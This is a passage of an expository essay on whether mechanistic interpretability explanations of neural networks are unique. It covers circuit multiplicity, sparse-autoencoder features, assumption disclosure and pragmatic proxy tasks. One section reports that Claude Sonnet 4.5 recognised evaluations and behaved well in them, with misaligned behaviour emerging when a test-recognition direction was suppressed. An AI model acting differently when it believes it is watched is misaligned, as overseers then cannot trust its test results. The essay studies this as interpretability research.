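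The total of 45,543 exaggerates how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. The first and third give the same formula for the output. They differ only in whether one neuron computes OR or copies its first input, and the output doesn't depend on that neuron in either reading. The four algorithms they could match to this network also use the same idea, "at least one but not both", with some labels reversed or a check repeated. It was still unclear where the "at least one" check happens, because either of two neurons could perform it. The result for the first network is harder to dismiss because its two algorithms have different intermediate steps.

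The 85 circuits had to pass only the weak kind of test in the first two rows of the OR gate table, so it is less surprising than it seems that there are so many. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably have ruled out many of them.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The numbers of readings and matches both fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to four, possibly because it had fewer spare neurons. Large language models do many tasks, so size alone is a poor guide to how many explanations fit them.

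The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. But they had built those layers with only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large models.

They conclude that the field's current standards do not guarantee a unique explanation. Choosing the sparsest circuit would not solve the problem, because having one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out, but they doubt that a unique explanation can always be found. Their doubt is supported by Sutter and colleagues' theorem that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm for its task.

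### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but several papers from 2026 look for alternative circuits in other ways. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the same task has several faithful circuits with little overlap. Suppose five connections add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a logit difference. Keeping only the first and last gives a total of 6, and so does keeping only the second and fourth. Twenty connections have more than a million subsets, so many totals must be nearly equal, and a small difference between totals doesn't change the model's answer if that answer leads by a large enough margin. The argument only requires the totals to agree. Two circuits with the same total may still respond differently when someone alters one of their parts, so stricter tests could separate them.

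If alternative circuits are interchangeable, a researcher who reports one of them has described one member of a class, and another member would have done as well. If they aren't, some of them misdescribe the computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found structurally different circuits that did the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its differing circuits could replace one another and found that they could not. The two papers may disagree because the first varied the inputs and the second varied reasonable choices of analysis.

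*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to the exhaustive approach of Méloux and colleagues. In pre-trained models from three families, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. We would expect the opposite from the argument from totals, since it takes a larger error to change a confident answer, so the two papers probably count different things.

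### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

An explanation also depends on the units researchers use to describe the network. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead analyse directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers call these directions latents or features, and can often say what a feature responds to, such as mentions of rugby.

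Some hoped that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a dictionary is complete and whether its features are indivisible. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and used two existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

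To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, Leask and colleagues added features to it from a larger one. A feature that improved the reconstruction supplied new information, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Features without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so they used the similarity of the directions to sort the rest.

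Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder (about 43%) had no close match in a smaller one with 768 features. One of these unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The share of unmatched features depends on the cut-off for a close match, which they chose by inspecting the data.

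Features that combine are a serious problem for uniqueness, whereas missing features are not, because an incomplete list doesn't contradict a longer one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features describes a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary with nine can have one feature for each combination and describe it as "blue square". Training penalises using several features at once, so it favours the second dictionary when there is room for nine features. A researcher who ablates features would find two responsible components with the first dictionary and one with the second, and both experiments would be sound.

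Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries, which expressed each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the originals. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

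### Stating what the evidence assumes

If the same results fit several mechanisms, a paper that names one of them is relying on assumptions as well as results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state those assumptions. They write that "Validation is not identification": a patching effect shows what changed after an intervention, but doesn't by itself establish which mechanism was responsible. For a circuit found by patching, they list three assumptions, namely that the circuit includes every causal route, that the patch didn't activate a dormant one, and that the output measure captures the behaviour in question.

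They take the practice from economics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages is expected to explain why the people who took part are comparable with those who didn't, and readers can then dispute the explanation. Lin and Liu ask for five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only associational.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
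4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

To show that this is needed, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a dedicated section on assumptions, six discussed some of their assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover several methods, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field, and only one person classified the papers.

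A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no section dedicated to assumptions. This adds almost nothing to the first audit, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, which can hardly show whether a paper has such a section. The coders also disagreed often. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 out of 1 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers made this substitution.

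Looking for a dedicated section can also miss the substance. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues' IOI paper for not stating that its circuit covers every causal route, and record no test that could have counted against its claims. But Wang and colleagues did define completeness, searched for cases where the circuit failed it, and reported large gaps. (Lin and Liu's summaries are not always exact. They say that about a third of the features in Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries were missing from the smaller ones, which is lower than the 43% in the comparison of 1,536 features with 768.)

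The proposal is reasonable even if the audits are weak evidence of how often papers ignore it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Stating an assumption shows readers which rival mechanisms the experiments didn't rule out, though it doesn't rule out any of them itself.

### Judging methods by what they can do

Another response is to judge an explanation by what it lets people do, rather than by whether it identifies the one true mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, argues for something close to this. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely but was disappointed with the progress. It now recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that track progress towards a real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince a researcher that they were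 closer to that goal.

Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had spent far more effort on them.

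The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The researchers say they learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. They then made the method a lower priority, though they still find it useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

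Joshi and colleagues object that this standard depends on what it tries to avoid, because success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy and then fail at the goal. In the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting the direction may have stopped the model from recognising tests and revealed how it would behave in real use. The direction may instead have also carried something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. Both explanations predict the rise from 0% to 8%, but they predict different behaviour outside a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises the second possibility in a note, calls it unlikely, and advises researchers to check for it.

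A pragmatist can answer that checking for it is just another task. Researchers could subtract the same direction on prompts that the model doesn't take for tests. If misaligned behaviour increased on those prompts too, that would favour the second account. Proxy tasks can also involve predicting the effects of interventions. For instance, if refusal depends on one direction, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The Google DeepMind team also warns against optimising for a single proxy. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception.

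The pragmatist also has to rule out fewer rivals than someone who wants the one true mechanism. If two mechanisms would lead to the same result wherever the method will be used, it makes no practical difference which is correct. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Sorting prompts into two classes only requires recovering the relevant variables up to a linear mixture. Steering requires finding the right subspace for a concept, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element.

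Both sides cite the poor results of sparse-autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data. The Google DeepMind team argues that they show the value of proxy tasks, which revealed a weakness that did not show up in reconstruction scores. Joshi and colleagues see a failure of identification, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over. They add that theory can predict such failures. If every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, researchers cannot separate sentiment from topic using those reviews alone, and the remedy is to collect reviews in which the two vary separately. This helps less when the confusion involves something researchers haven't thought of.

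The objection is a good reason to distrust success on one proxy. It is weaker against researchers who keep designing new tasks to detect rival mechanisms, because they are already identifying the mechanism as far as their goal requires. They have no proof of which rivals remain, but for future models, which nobody can test yet, such a proof would rest on assumptions that might not hold.

### Several true explanations at different levels

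Philosophers of science have long pointed out that one event can have several correct explanations. "The network adds three numbers" and "the network adds the first two numbers, then the third" can both be true, because the second only gives more detail. Likewise, a claim about a layer need not conflict with a claim about one head within it. Some explanations that seem to compete turn out to be compatible once researchers specify the level of description they are using.

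*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* therefore compares explanations only at a fixed level of detail, and accepts that one circuit may have other explanations at other levels. It also proves that if two language models give the same outputs on a set of texts, some third model gives those outputs too and has a circuit that both of the original circuits correctly simplify. The theorem doesn't show that two rival explanations are both true of the network a researcher is studying, because the third model may be a different network.

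Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, so that their explanations would compete at the same level. "At least one but not both" and "only the first or only the second" are equally detailed accounts of XOR, and neither is a summary of the other, so we can't reconcile them by treating them as descriptions at different levels.

Some rival explanations at the same level stop conflicting when researchers state them more modestly. In the OR gate, "only a matters" and "only b matters" are both false, as setting one neuron at a time shows, but the weaker claims "a is enough for the output" and "b is enough for the output" are both true. Other rival explanations may predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different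 terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The rival explanations that matter for safety usually describe the model at the same level and predict different behavior on untested inputs. For example, a model may refuse requests because they are harmful or because they contain words that usually accompany harm. Both explanations fit the results if every harmful request tested so far contained those words, but they predict different responses to a harmful request phrased without them. Someone who needs to rely on the refusal therefore has to test such a request.
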